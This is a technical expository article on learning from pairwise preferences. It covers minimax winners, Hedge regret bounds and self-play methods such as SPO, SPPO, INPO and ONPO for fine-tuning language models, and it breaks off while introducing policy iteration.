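# Self-play against a preference oracle with no-regret learners at each state of a Markov decision process

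## The problem: improving a policy when only comparisons are available

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a system to act by trial and feedback. In its standard form, the feedback is a reward, a number attached to what the system does, and the goal is to maximize the average reward. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person, or a model standing in for one, instead compares two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, without scoring either. People often find comparing easier than scoring. Researchers have used such comparisons in robotics, recommendation and web search, and more recently to fine-tune large language models, where the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

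The usual method fits a scoring function to the comparisons, then maximises it as a reward. Another line of work skips the score. It treats the comparison as a game between two policies (rules for choosing actions) and looks for a policy that no rival beats on average. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that a policy can reach this goal by playing against itself, and named their algorithm Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, extended the idea to tasks with very long or endless horizons with an algorithm called Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI). Both algorithms combine a decision process, an oracle that compares outcomes, a definition of winning that still works when preferences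 are circular, and a simple learning rule called Hedge.

### States, policies and histories

A Markov decision process describes a task as a sequence of steps. At each step, the system picks an action and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. These probabilities are called the transitions.

As an example, a robot carries a tray from the kitchen through a hall to the dining table. In the kitchen it can walk or run. Walking always gets it to the hall with the tray level, but when it runs, the tray arrives tilted two times in ten. In the hall it again walks or runs, and then the episode ends. The task has three states (kitchen, hall with level tray, hall with tilted tray), two actions, and a horizon (the number of actions in an episode) of two.

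A trajectory is the complete record of states and actions in one episode, such as (kitchen, run, hall with level tray, walk). Six trajectories are possible here. A history is the record up to the moment of choice, including the present state but not the next action. A robot in the hall with a level tray could have reached that state through two histories, since it either walked or ran and was lucky. A Markov policy depends only on the present state (and perhaps the time step), so it must treat both histories alike, while a history-dependent policy can distinguish them.

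When each step earns its own reward, some Markov policy is always among the best, so a policy can ignore the past without doing worse. This can fail when whole trajectories are compared. Suppose a diner likes deliveries in which the robot runs exactly one of the two legs, because they are quick but not reckless. The robot should then run the second leg only if it walked the first, but the state "hall with level tray" does not record whether it did. Letting policies depend on history makes the set of policies larger. The tray task has 8 deterministic Markov policies and 16 deterministic history-dependent ones, and the gap widens fast as episodes lengthen.

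### The preference oracle

A preference oracle is a function that takes two outcomes and returns how strongly the first is preferred to the second. In practice it might be a person, a model trained on human comparisons, or a language model prompted to judge between two outputs. The outcomes compared are whole trajectories in SPO and single state-action pairs in HPI.

The most direct way to express the answer is as a probability. Write $P(z \succ z')$ for the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers outcome $z$ to outcome $z'$. Since one of the two must win, $P(z \succ z') = 1 - P(z' \succ z)$, and an outcome set against itself gets one half. The algebra is cleaner with the answer centred at zero, and this centred answer is the preference margin. Two scales are in use:

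| Scale | Margin | Range | If 70% prefer $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | $2P(z \succ z') - 1$ | $[-1, 1]$ | $+0.4$ |
| HPI, when it starts from a probability | $P(z \succ z') - \tfrac12$ | $[-\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$ | $+0.2$ |

On either scale, swapping the two outcomes flips the sign of the margin. This antisymmetry makes the margin of any outcome against itself zero. Colaço Carr and colleagues allow any real-valued antisymmetric function as a margin, including a difference between two rewards. Guarantees scale with the range, so comparing bounds across the two conventions requires rescaling one of them by a factor of two. Margins below are on $[-1, 1]$ unless stated otherwise.

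A margin built from a probability measures how often one outcome is preferred to another, not how much better it is. If everyone very slightly prefers a delivery that arrives one second earlier, the margin is $+1$, its maximum.

The margin between two policies is the oracle's expected answer when each policy independently generates a trajectory and the oracle compares the pair. Like the margin between trajectories, it is antisymmetric, so two policies can be compared head-to-head just as two trajectories can.

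### Where cycles come from

A reward function $r$ puts all outcomes on one line. If it explains the preferences at all, then $z$ beats $z'$ exactly when $r(z) > r(z')$. A cycle, in which $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $x$, would require $r(x) > r(y) > r(z) > r(x)$, and no numbers satisfy that. Reproducing the strength of the preferences as well is harder still. A margin $M$ equals a difference of rewards only if margins add up along chains:

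$$M(x, z) = M(x, y) + M(y, z) \quad \text{for all } x, y, z.$$

An oracle can fail this condition even if its preferences contain no cycle. If it prefers $A$ to $B$ by $0.2$, $B$ to $C$ by $0.2$, and $A$ to $C$ by $0.9$, the outcomes have a consistent order, but the margins are not differences of any score, because the first two would require the third to be $0.4$.

Cycles do not require confused raters. Suppose three people watch three deliveries, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and each ranks them consistently:

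| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cares about speed) | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
| 2 (cares about steadiness) | $y$ | $z$ | $x$ |
| 3 (cares about quiet) | $z$ | $x$ | $y$ |

Suppose three raters compare $x$, $y$ and $z$. Raters 1 and 3 prefer $x$ to $y$, raters 1 and 2 prefer $y$ to $z$, and raters 2 and 3 prefer $z$ to $x$. Each majority is two to one, a margin of $+\tfrac13$, and the majorities form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it can appear whenever an oracle combines several people's judgements. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) report in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* that sets of options in which no single one beats all the others turn up regularly in practice.

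The same table also produces a cycle with a single judge. Let the rows be three criteria, and let the judge prefer whichever delivery is better on two of them. Colaço Carr and colleagues credit this observation to K. O. May in 1954, and give the position, speed and stability of a robot as an example. The judge is certain of every comparison, so the margins in the cycle are $+1$, compared with $+\tfrac13$ for the three voters.

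The difference in size arises because a rater with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements in a cycle. Over a population of such raters, the three winning probabilities therefore sum to at most 2, and the three margins on the $[-1, 1]$ scale sum to at most 1. The three voters above reach this limit. A stronger cycle requires some raters whose own judgements are cyclic.

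### A winner that always exists

When preferences form a cycle, every option in it loses to another, but randomising between options can avoid this. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each throw with probability one third cannot be beaten on average, though any fixed throw can be. A minimax winner generalises this idea to policies. It is a policy, possibly randomised, whose average margin against every other policy is at least zero. Dudík and colleagues introduced the same idea to the study of learning from pairwise comparisons, calling it the von Neumann winner.

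In symbols, collect the margins between $n$ options in a matrix $M$, with the row option as the first outcome. If one player draws a row from the distribution $p$ and the other draws a column from $q$, the average margin is $p^\top M q$. The row player wants it large and the column player wants it small, so this is a zero-sum game. A minimax winner solves

$$\max_p \min_q \; p^\top M q .$$

A distribution that ties or beats everything must exist. Let $v$ be the largest average margin that the row player can guarantee whatever the column player does. Because $M$ is antisymmetric, the game is the same for both players, so the column player can also guarantee $v$, which limits the row player to $-v$. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the most that one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can limit it. So $v = -v$, which means $v = 0$, and any distribution that guarantees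 $v$ ties or beats everything. The argument requires no reward and allows cyclic preferences.

Swamy and colleagues use a three-option matrix whose winner is less obvious than the one in rock-paper-scissors:

| | against $a$ | against $b$ | against $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $0$ | $+\tfrac25$ | $-1$ |
| $b$ | $-\tfrac25$ | $0$ | $+1$ |
| $c$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $0$ |

Option $a$ beats $b$ in 70% of comparisons, $b$ always beats $c$, and $c$ always beats $a$. The unique minimax winner plays $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities $\tfrac{5}{12}$, $\tfrac{5}{12}$ and $\tfrac16$. Its average margins are:

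- against $a$: $\tfrac{5}{12}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{5}{12}\cdot(-\tfrac25) + \tfrac16\cdot 1 = -\tfrac16 + \tfrac16 = 0$
- against $b$: $\tfrac{5}{12}\cdot\tfrac25 + \tfrac{5}{12}\cdot 0 + \tfrac16\cdot(-1) = \tfrac16 - \tfrac16 = 0$
- against $c$: $\tfrac{5}{12}\cdot(-1) + \tfrac{5}{12}\cdot 1 + \tfrac16\cdot 0 = 0$

In any three-way cycle, the weight on each option is proportional to the size of the margin between the other two. Here that gives $1 : 1 : \tfrac25$, which normalises to the numbers above.

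The margins in this cycle sum to $2.4$, far above the limit of 1 for consistent raters. To produce them, 70% of the raters would have to hold circular preferences, preferring $b$ to $c$, $c$ to $a$ and $a$ to $b$. The matrix is therefore more useful as a test case for algorithms than as a model of a likely group of raters.

The Borda and Copeland winners are poor training targets because duplicating an option can change them. The Borda winner is the option with the best average margin against an opponent chosen uniformly at random. The row sums of the matrix are $-\tfrac35$, $+\tfrac35$ and $0$, so the Borda winner is $b$. Dudík and colleagues define the Copeland winner as the option that wins the most pairwise contests, and here all three tie with one win each. (Swamy and colleagues define it by row sums, which makes it $b$.) If a copy of $a$ is added, the row sum of $b$ falls to $+\tfrac15$,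 that of $c$ rises to $+1$, and $c$ becomes both the Borda and the Copeland winner, although nobody's opinion has changed. The minimax winner divides its weight of $\tfrac{5}{12}$ on $a$ between the two copies. Duplicates matter in training because many members of a large policy class behave identically.

For a task with several steps, we can treat each deterministic policy as one option and fill the matrix with average margins between policies. The tray task with full histories gives a 16-by-16 matrix, and the existence argument still holds. A mixture over policies then means drawing one policy before the episode starts and following it to the end, which differs from averaging action probabilities in each state. If "always walk" and "always run" are mixed half and half, the robot never walks one leg and runs the other, whereas averaging their action probabilities in each state makes it do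 so half the time. A single history-dependent policy can imitate the mixture exactly by tossing a coin in the kitchen to choose between walking and running, then repeating that choice in the hall. A Markov policy cannot do this, because it sees only the current state, and the tray can be level in the hall whether the robot walked or ran in the kitchen.

If the margin is the difference of two rewards, the minimax winner is also the best policy for that reward. Swamy and colleagues say this holds for any reward that explains the preferences, but that claim needs a qualification when outcomes are random. Suppose the tray robot always walks the second leg, and a delivery is worth $1$ if it walked the first leg, $2$ if it ran and kept the tray level, and $-10$ if the tray tilted. Running earns $0.8 \cdot 2 - 0.2 \cdot 10 = -0.4$ on average, so walking is better under this reward. But if the oracle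 reports only which of two deliveries has the higher reward, running wins 80% of the time, a margin of $+0.6$, and the minimax winner runs. Colaço Carr and colleagues make the corresponding point about the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model in which the probability of a choice is a logistic function of the difference in reward. Reporting only which delivery is better gives no information about how bad a tilted tray is, and no method of solving the game can recover that information.

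Algorithms only approximate a minimax winner, so we need to measure how close they get. The optimality gap of a policy is the largest average margin by which any policy beats it. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policy is a minimax winner. On the $[-1, 1]$ scale, a gap of $\varepsilon$ means that no opponent wins more than a fraction $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$ of comparisons. Swamy and colleagues add the gaps of both players, which gives twice this number when the players are identical.

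### Regret and the Hedge rule

A few lines of algebra solve the game when there are three options, but a matrix with one row per policy is too large to write down, so the practical approach is to improve by repeated play. Online learning theory provides both a method for doing this and a standard for judging whether it succeeds.

In each of $T$ rounds a learner chooses a distribution $p_t$ over $n$ actions. It then sees a payoff $u_t(i)$ in $[-1, 1]$ for every action $i$, including those it did not take, and collects the average $\sum_i p_t(i)\,u_t(i)$. Its regret is the gap to the best fixed action in hindsight:

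$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^T u_t(i) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^T \sum_i p_t(i)\,u_t(i).$$

A no-regret learner has regret that, divided by the number of rounds $T$, goes to zero as $T$ grows. Regret compares the learner with the best single action held throughout, since no learner could match the best action in each round without foresight.

A learner that never randomises fails this test. Suppose it plays the three-option matrix against an opponent who knows its rule and can predict each choice. The opponent answers $a$ with $c$, $b$ with $a$, and $c$ with $b$, so the learner receives at most $-\tfrac25$ in every round. Because the game has value zero, some fixed option scores at least zero on average against the opponent's choices over the $T$ rounds. The regret is therefore at least $\tfrac25 T$ for any deterministic rule.

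Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, avoids the trap by moving its probabilities gradually. It starts with the uniform distribution and after each round sets

$$p_{t+1}(i) = \frac{p_t(i)\,e^{\eta u_t(i)}}{\sum_j p_t(j)\,e^{\eta u_t(j)}},$$

where $\eta > 0$ is the learning rate. Suppose $\eta = 0.5$ and the opponent plays $b$ in the first round of the three-option game. The payoffs are $+\tfrac25$ for $a$, $0$ for $b$ and $-1$ for $c$, and the probabilities move from one third each to about $0.43$, $0.35$ and $0.21$. Unrolling the rule shows that the probability of an action is always proportional to the exponential of $\eta$ times its total payoff so far. Past success counts, but no action ever drops to zero.

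*Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) includes a compact version of the standard proof that Hedge has no regret. Give each action the weight $e^{\eta \times (\text{total payoff so far})}$ and follow the sum of the weights, $W$, which starts at $n$. At the end $W$ is at least as large as the weight of the best action, so

$$\log W_{\text{end}} \;\ge\; \eta \cdot (\text{total payoff of the best action}).$$

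In a single round $W$ grows by the factor $\sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{\eta u_t(i)}$. For $\eta \le 1$ the inequality $e^x \le 1 + x + x^2$ applies, and together with $\log(1+x) \le x$ it shows that $\log W$ rises in that round by at most $\eta$ times the learner's own payoff, plus $\eta^2$. Summing over the rounds gives

$$\log W_{\text{end}} \;\le\; \log n + \eta \cdot (\text{total payoff of the learner}) + \eta^2 T.$$

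Putting the two bounds on $\log W_{\text{end}}$ together and dividing by $\eta$ yields

$$\text{Regret}(T) \;\le\; \frac{\log n}{\eta} + \eta T ,$$

and the choice $\eta = \sqrt{\log n / T}$, allowed once $T \ge \log n$, makes the right-hand side $2\sqrt{T \log n}$. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the average regret per round is at most about $0.021$. With a thousand actions it is at most about $0.053$, since the number of actions enters only through its logarithm. To halve the average regret takes four times as many rounds.

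No better proof could remove the square root from Hedge's regret bound. In *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) constructed sequences of payoffs between 0 and 1 that force Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, to a regret of $\sqrt{T \ln n / 2}$, which matches the best known upper bound. They also proved a lower bound two thirds as large for every schedule that varies the learning rate from round to round. For payoffs in $[-1, 1]$, the first bound doubles to $\sqrt{2T \ln n}$, so the short proof above overstates the worst case by a factor of about 1.4.

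The proof requires only that the payoffs in each round be set before the learner's random draw, though whoever sets them may know the distribution $p_t$ in full. The payoffs may depend on earlier rounds, including the learner's past actions, and need not follow a fixed distribution. The proof works by tracking $W$. An action with a large total payoff makes $W$ large, and $W$ can become large only if the learner, whose probabilities are proportional to the weights in $W$, has earned nearly as much itself. When the payoffs are margins against an opponent, that opponent may therefore adapt to the learner, and it may even be a copy of the learner.

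## One decision: a Hedge learner that plays against itself

If the opponent is a copy of the learner, Hedge becomes a way of finding a minimax winner. The simplest setting has one state and one choice among $n$ options, after which the episode ends. A policy is then just a distribution $p$ over the options. In round $t$ the learner plays $p_t$, and each option $i$ receives its average margin against that same distribution:

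$$u_t(i) = \sum_j M_{ij}\, p_t(j).$$

Swamy and colleagues proved that the average of the resulting policies approaches a minimax winner, and that any no-regret learner can replace Hedge.

### One learner instead of two

If both players use a minimax winner $p^*$, neither can gain by switching, because $p^*$ ties or beats every opponent from either side of the game. The pair $(p^*, p^*)$ is therefore a solution of the game.

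The older way to find a solution is to train two no-regret learners against each other, which the literature on pairwise comparisons calls dueling. Let the row learner play $p_t$ and the column learner $q_t$. What one earns the other loses, so their own payoffs cancel when we add the two regrets:

$$\text{Regret}_p(T) + \text{Regret}_q(T) = T\left[\max_i\,(M\bar q)_i - \min_j\,(\bar p^\top M)_j\right],$$

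where $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are the averages over the $T$ rounds. The bracket is the two-sided gap of the averages. Both regrets grow more slowly than $T$, so the gap goes to zero.

Antisymmetry makes one of these learners redundant. The row learner's payoff vector in round $t$ is $Mq_t$, and the column learner's is $-M^\top p_t$, which equals $Mp_t$. If both start from the same distribution and follow the same update rule, they therefore have the same payoffs and the same distribution in every round. (Learners that randomise their updates also need to share their random numbers.) A single learner that plays against its own current policy produces the same sequence, and the two-sided gap of its average policy is $2\,\text{Regret}(T)/T$.

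For a single learner there is also a shorter proof. Any policy has margin zero against itself, so the learner earns exactly nothing in each round. Its regret is then the total payoff of the best fixed option:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^T u_t(i) = T \max_i\,(M\bar p)_i .$$

The last maximum is the optimality gap of $\bar p$, so the gap equals the average regret. The gap is at most $2\sqrt{\log n / T}$ when Hedge uses its tuned learning rate. Because there is only one decision, drawing one of the iterates at random gives the same behaviour as averaging their probabilities, so $\bar p$ is the average policy in either sense.

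Swamy and colleagues recommend the single learner partly because adversarial training of two neural networks is known to be unstable. With exact updates, though, one learner follows the same path as two identical learners would, including any cycling. It does use less memory and computation, which matters when each policy is a large network.

### Running the three-option matrix

The three-option matrix from the previous section shows why the learner should move gradually. If it switches entirely to the best response to its current choice in each round, it cycles from $a$ to $c$ to $b$ and back to $a$ forever. Averaging its choices does not help, because the average after every full cycle is uniform, and $b$ beats the uniform policy by $0.2$.

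Hedge starts from the uniform distribution, where the payoffs are $-0.2$ for $a$, $+0.2$ for $b$ and $0$ for $c$. With a learning rate of 1 it multiplies the three probabilities by $e^{-0.2}$, $e^{0.2}$ and $1$, then renormalises, which gives $(0.269, 0.402, 0.329)$. Further rounds work the same way:

| Round | Iterate ($a$, $b$, $c$) | Gap of iterate | Average so far ($a$, $b$, $c$) | Gap of average |
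|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.269, 0.402, 0.329 | 0.221 | 0.301, 0.368, 0.331 | 0.211 |
| 3 | 0.224, 0.493, 0.283 | 0.194 | 0.275, 0.409, 0.315 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.201, 0.586, 0.212 | 0.132 | 0.257, 0.454, 0.289 | 0.187 |
| 5 | 0.202, 0.656, 0.142 | 0.121 | 0.246, 0.494, 0.260 | 0.162 |
| 10 | 0.486, 0.492, 0.022 | 0.175 | 0.294, 0.554, 0.153 | 0.069 |
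| 20 | 0.155, 0.183, 0.663 | 0.601 | 0.430, 0.375, 0.195 | 0.056 |
| 30 | 0.202, 0.798, 0.001 | 0.318 | 0.314, 0.506, 0.180 | 0.055 |

The minimax winner is $(0.417, 0.417, 0.167)$. The iterates circle it in widening loops, and by round 30 the learner has almost stopped playing $c$. Their average stays much closer to the winner but improves slowly after round 10. The learning rate of 1 is far too large for the theorem to be useful, since the regret bound becomes $\log 3 + T$, which guarantees nothing. At the tuned rate, about $0.01$ for 10,000 rounds, the gap of the average is at most $0.021$, the regret bound given earlier.

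Swamy and colleagues ran a test of this kind on three-option cycles with different strengths of preference. SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly in each cycle. A learner that repeatedly refitted a reward model usually ended up playing a single option, because a reward has to rank the three options.

### Why the last iterate drifts away

The widening loops are not an accident of this matrix. They appear whenever the winner $p^*$ mixes all the options, and a few lines of algebra show why. Measure the distance from the winner to the current iterate by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

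$$D_t = \sum_i p^*(i) \log \frac{p^*(i)}{p_t(i)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows without limit as $p_t$ abandons an option that the winner uses. Substituting the Hedge rule gives the change in one round:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = \log \sum_i p_t(i)\, e^{\eta u_t(i)} \;-\; \eta \sum_i p^*(i)\, u_t(i).$$

The last sum is the winner's average margin against $p_t$. It is zero because a winner that mixes all options must tie with every one of them. If it beat some option, it would also beat itself on average, because it plays that option part of the time. The logarithm is at least zero because, by Jensen's inequality, the log of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents. Here the average of the exponents is $\eta \sum_i p_t(i)\, u_t(i)$, which is $\eta$ times the learner's margin against itself and therefore also zero. Hence $D_{t+1} \ge D_t$, with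 equality only if $p_t$ is already a minimax winner.

By this measure, the last iterate is therefore never closer to the winner than the uniform policy the learner started from. In the run above, $D_t$ rises from $0.07$ in round 1 to $0.21$ in round 10 and $0.92$ in round 30. If the winner is unique and the learner does not start there, $D_t$ grows without limit at any fixed learning rate. If $D_t$ were bounded, the iterates would stay in a region where each round adds at least some fixed positive amount to $D_t$, so it could not stay bounded.

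A smaller learning rate slows the drift but does not reverse it. Each round increases $D_t$ by at most $\eta^2$, so at the tuned rate the total increase over all $T$ rounds is at most $\log n$.

When the winner never plays some options, it can beat a policy that still plays them. The last sum in the formula is then positive and reduces $D_t$. In the extreme case, the winner plays only one option.

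### When one option beats all the others

Suppose that option $i^*$ beats every rival by at least $\Delta$, and that no rival beats another by more than $\Delta$. When the opponent plays $i^*$, $i^*$ ties and every rival loses by at least $\Delta$. When the opponent plays a rival, $i^*$ wins by at least $\Delta$ and no rival wins by more than $\Delta$. Since the opponent plays $i^*$ with probability $p_t(i^*)$ in round $t$, $i^*$ earns on average at least $p_t(i^*)\Delta$ more than any rival in that round.

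Hedge therefore never gives $i^*$ a lower probability than another option, so $p_t(i^*)$ is at least $1/n$. Each round multiplies the odds of any rival against $i^*$ by at most $e^{-\eta\Delta/n}$. With $\eta = 1$, each rival's probability falls below $1/T$ after about $(n/\Delta)\log T$ rounds, and almost all the regret comes before then. The gap of the average is thus of order $n \log T/(\Delta T)$, which is much smaller than the usual $\sqrt{\log n/T}$ for long runs.

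Swamy and colleagues proved a version that also allows several nearly tied winners, with a bound of $(1 + 2n\log T)/(\Delta T)$. They present it as a bound on the two-sided gap but leave out the factor of 2 that appears in their main theorem, so the bound as written holds for the one-sided optimality gap.

They present the result as covering preferences that come from a reward, but its condition excludes many such preferences. For example, if three options have rewards $1$, $0.9$ and $0$ and the margins are differences of reward, the best option beats the runner-up by only $0.1$, while the runner-up beats the worst by $0.9$. An easier argument works whenever the margins are differences of reward. The difference in payoff between two options is the same against every opponent, so the odds in favour of the best option grow by a constant factor each round. The last iterate therefore converges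 too, and exponentially fast.

The fast rate needs a large, fixed learning rate. The general bound gives no useful guarantee at that setting, so the user must know beforehand that a clear winner exists. The fast bound also grows in proportion to $n$, while the general bound grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Swamy and colleagues proved the fast bound for Hedge over whole policies, where $n$ is exponential in the number of states. A task with ten states and two actions in each has 1,024 deterministic Markov policies. If the best one wins by $\Delta = 0.1$, the fast bound becomes smaller than the general one only after about eight billion rounds. The proof does not cover a separate learner at each state.

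### Optimistic Hedge

A small change to the rule gives a gap of order $1/T$ whether or not a clear winner exists. Ordinary Hedge protects the learner against payoffs that jump unpredictably from one round to the next. In self-play they cannot jump, because the opponent is the learner itself and moves slowly. Optimistic Hedge uses the latest payoff as a forecast of the next one and counts it an extra time, removing the previous forecast:

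$$p_{t+1}(i) \;\propto\; p_t(i)\, e^{\eta\,(2u_t(i) - u_{t-1}(i))}.$$

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, explain the gain through a sharper regret bound. For some fixed constant $\kappa > 0$,

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \frac{\log n}{\eta} + \eta \sum_{t} \max_i |u_t(i) - u_{t-1}(i)|^2 - \frac{\kappa}{\eta} \sum_{t} \lVert p_t - p_{t-1} \rVert_1^2 .$$

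The first sum raises the regret bound when forecasts are wrong, and the second lowers it when $p_t$ changes between rounds. In self-play $u_t - u_{t-1} = M(p_t - p_{t-1})$, and no margin exceeds 1 in size, so the forecast error is at most the size of the change in $p_t$. For small enough $\eta$ the decrease is at least as large as the increase in every round after the first, so the regret is at most $\log n/\eta + \eta$ however long the game lasts. With three options and $\eta = \tfrac14$ this is less than 5. After 10,000 rounds the gap of the average is below $0.0005$, compared with $0.021$ for ordinary Hedge.

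The last iterate also improves on the three-option matrix. At the same learning rate of 1, which is larger than this proof allows, optimistic Hedge reaches $(0.422, 0.438, 0.140)$ in round 20, with a gap of $0.035$ and a KL divergence of $0.003$. Ordinary Hedge has a gap of $0.601$ and a divergence of $0.53$ in the same round. Swamy and colleagues suggest optimistic mirror descent, the family of rules that includes optimistic Hedge, when the last iterate has to converge.

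In general games the cancellation fails. A player's payoffs change when the other players move, and the amount its regret bound subtracts for its own movement cannot offset the amount added for theirs. Bounds on an individual player's regret therefore took longer to improve. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, lists bounds of order $T^{1/4}$ in 2015, $T^{1/6}$ for two players in 2020, $\log^4 T$ in 2021 and $\log T$ in 2026.

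Ha then proved a bound that does not depend on $T$, provided every player uses optimistic Hedge with a sufficiently small fixed learning rate. The proof is non-constructive, so it does not give a value for the constant or a way to determine how small the learning rate must be. Two other methods from 2026 have explicit constants, but each requires solving an inner problem in every round. For comparisons between two copies of one policy, the simple cancellation already gives a constant of known size, so Ha's theorem matters mainly for games with more players or with payoffs that do not sum to zero.

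### Single-turn language models

Fine-tuning a language model on single replies fits the one-decision case. The prompt is a context, meaning information that is fixed before the choice, and the whole reply counts as one action. Each prompt $x$ then poses its own game, with its own margins and its own Hedge learner:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)},$$

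where $P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is the probability that the oracle prefers reply $y$ to a reply from the current model. Using win probabilities in place of margins changes nothing except the scale, since a learning rate of $\eta$ on probabilities equals $\eta/2$ on margins.

Nobody can compute this update exactly, because renormalising means summing over every possible reply. Three methods approximate it by regression, training the network so that its log-probabilities change by roughly as much as they would under the exact Hedge update.

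Wu, Sun and colleagues developed SPPO (*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, 2024) independently of SPO. For each prompt they sample five replies and estimate each reply's win rate against all five. They then fit the change in log-probability, $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, to $\eta\,(\text{win rate} - \tfrac{1}{2})$. Subtracting one half replaces the renormalisation, so a reply that wins half its comparisons keeps its probability and better ones gain. If the regression is exact, the average policy has a gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

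Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, introduced INPO, a method that avoids estimating win rates. INPO takes the difference in log-probability between two replies to the same prompt, which cancels the renormalising factor, and fits it to a constant whose sign favours the reply the oracle preferred. This works because the second reply also comes from the current model, so a single comparison with it is an unbiased but noisy sample of the first reply's win rate. They proved that on average the fit has the same solution as one using the true win rates.

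INPO also adds a penalty of strength $\tau$ for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from. This penalty counteracts the drift. In each round, the KL divergence from the solution is multiplied by $1 - \eta\tau$ and then grows by at most a constant times $\eta^2$. With a learning rate that falls over time, the last iterate converges at a rate of order $1/(\tau^2 T)$. It converges to the winner of the penalised game, which generally differs from the minimax winner.

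ONPO, from a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, drops the penalty and uses the optimistic update. In each round, it fits two models to the same comparisons, one that records the accumulated payoffs and one that adds the forecast. The stated two-sided gap of the average policy is $4\sqrt{D}/T$, where $D$ is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting model. The constant looks too small when $D$ exceeds $\tfrac14$, because the theorem then uses $\eta = \tfrac12$ and the leading term of the regret, $D/\eta$, grows in proportion to $D$ rather than $\sqrt{D}$. This does not affect the $1/T$ rate.

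All three guarantees require conditions far from those of actual training. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $n = 32{,}000^{500}$ possible replies of 500 tokens, and $\log n$ is about 5,200. Starting from a uniform policy, Hedge would need more than 20,000 rounds before its bound of $2\sqrt{\log n/T}$ fell below 1, the largest possible gap, whereas Wu and colleagues trained for three rounds.

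They also set $\eta$ to 1,000. An exact update with this value would multiply the odds of choosing a reply with a 60% win rate over one with a 50% win rate by $e^{100}$. This is practically the same as switching to the best response, which cycles on the three-option matrix. Training makes one pass over 20,000 prompts per round, which presumably changes the network much less than an exact update would.

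The experiments also train on selected pairs, although the argument for replacing win rates with single comparisons assumes two replies drawn independently from the current model. SPPO keeps only the best and worst of five replies, and the ONPO experiments use a tournament to pick a preferred and a rejected reply from eight. All three methods return the last model rather than the average. A theorem supports this choice for INPO but not for SPPO, because without a penalty the last iterate of Hedge drifts whenever the winner gives every reply positive probability.

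The methods nevertheless did well on the benchmarks of their day, with models of seven or eight billion parameters that have long been superseded. AlpacaEval 2.0 used a version of GPT-4 to compare a model's replies to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's, and corrected the win rate for length. SPPO raised the win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 17.1% to 24.8% in its first round, 26.9% in its second and 28.5% in its third. An iterated version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which assumes the Bradley-Terry model, peaked at 24.2% in the same set-up. In the 2025 comparison, which started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, iterated DPO scored 28.3%, SPPO 38.5%, INPO 44.2% and ONPO 48.6%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts, INPO scored slightly higher than ONPO, 37.0% to 36.4%.

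These scores do not measure the optimality gap, because the judge in the benchmark is not the oracle that defined the game. In one comparison, Wu and colleagues used the training oracle, a small preference model called PairRM, as the judge. Each round of SPPO beat the one before, but in the final round SPPO's model lost to one trained with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a rival method that fits differences between pairs of replies. They attribute this to PairRM's bias toward long replies, which the IPO model produced often. Whatever the reason, a minimax winner of the PairRM game would not have lost to the IPO model on average, so three rounds of SPPO had not produced a minimax winner.

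## Many states with a reward: Hedge at each state as policy iteration

Running Hedge over whole policies is impractical in a task with many states, because there are exponentially many policies to weight. Instead, we can place a local learner at each state, a Hedge learner that chooses only the action taken there. But the payoff of an action then depends on what the learners at later states do. When the task has an ordinary reward, a small change to policy iteration solves this problem.

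### Policy iteration

Policy iteration repeats two steps. The first step evaluates the current policy $\pi$ by computing the Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ of every action $a$ in every state $s$. This Q-value is the total reward expected from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The second step switches to the greedy policy, which takes an action with the highest Q-value in each state. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average of its Q-values weighted by $\pi$'s action probabilities.

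Suppose the tray robot starts in the kitchen. It can leave the tray on the counter, which earns $0.6$ and ends the episode, or carry it into the hall, which earns nothing yet. In the hall it can turn towards the dining table and earn $1$, or towards the garden and earn $0$. The best policy is to carry the tray to the table.

If the first policy chooses every action with probability one half, the hall has value $0.5$. In the kitchen, carrying then has a Q-value of $0.5$ and the counter has $0.6$, so the kitchen has value $0.55$. The greedy policy picks the counter in the kitchen and the table in the hall, and earns $0.6$. In the next evaluation carrying has a Q-value of $1$, because the robot now picks the table in the hall, and the next greedy policy earns $1$. The first greedy step made the wrong choice in the kitchen only because the policy in the hall was still poor.

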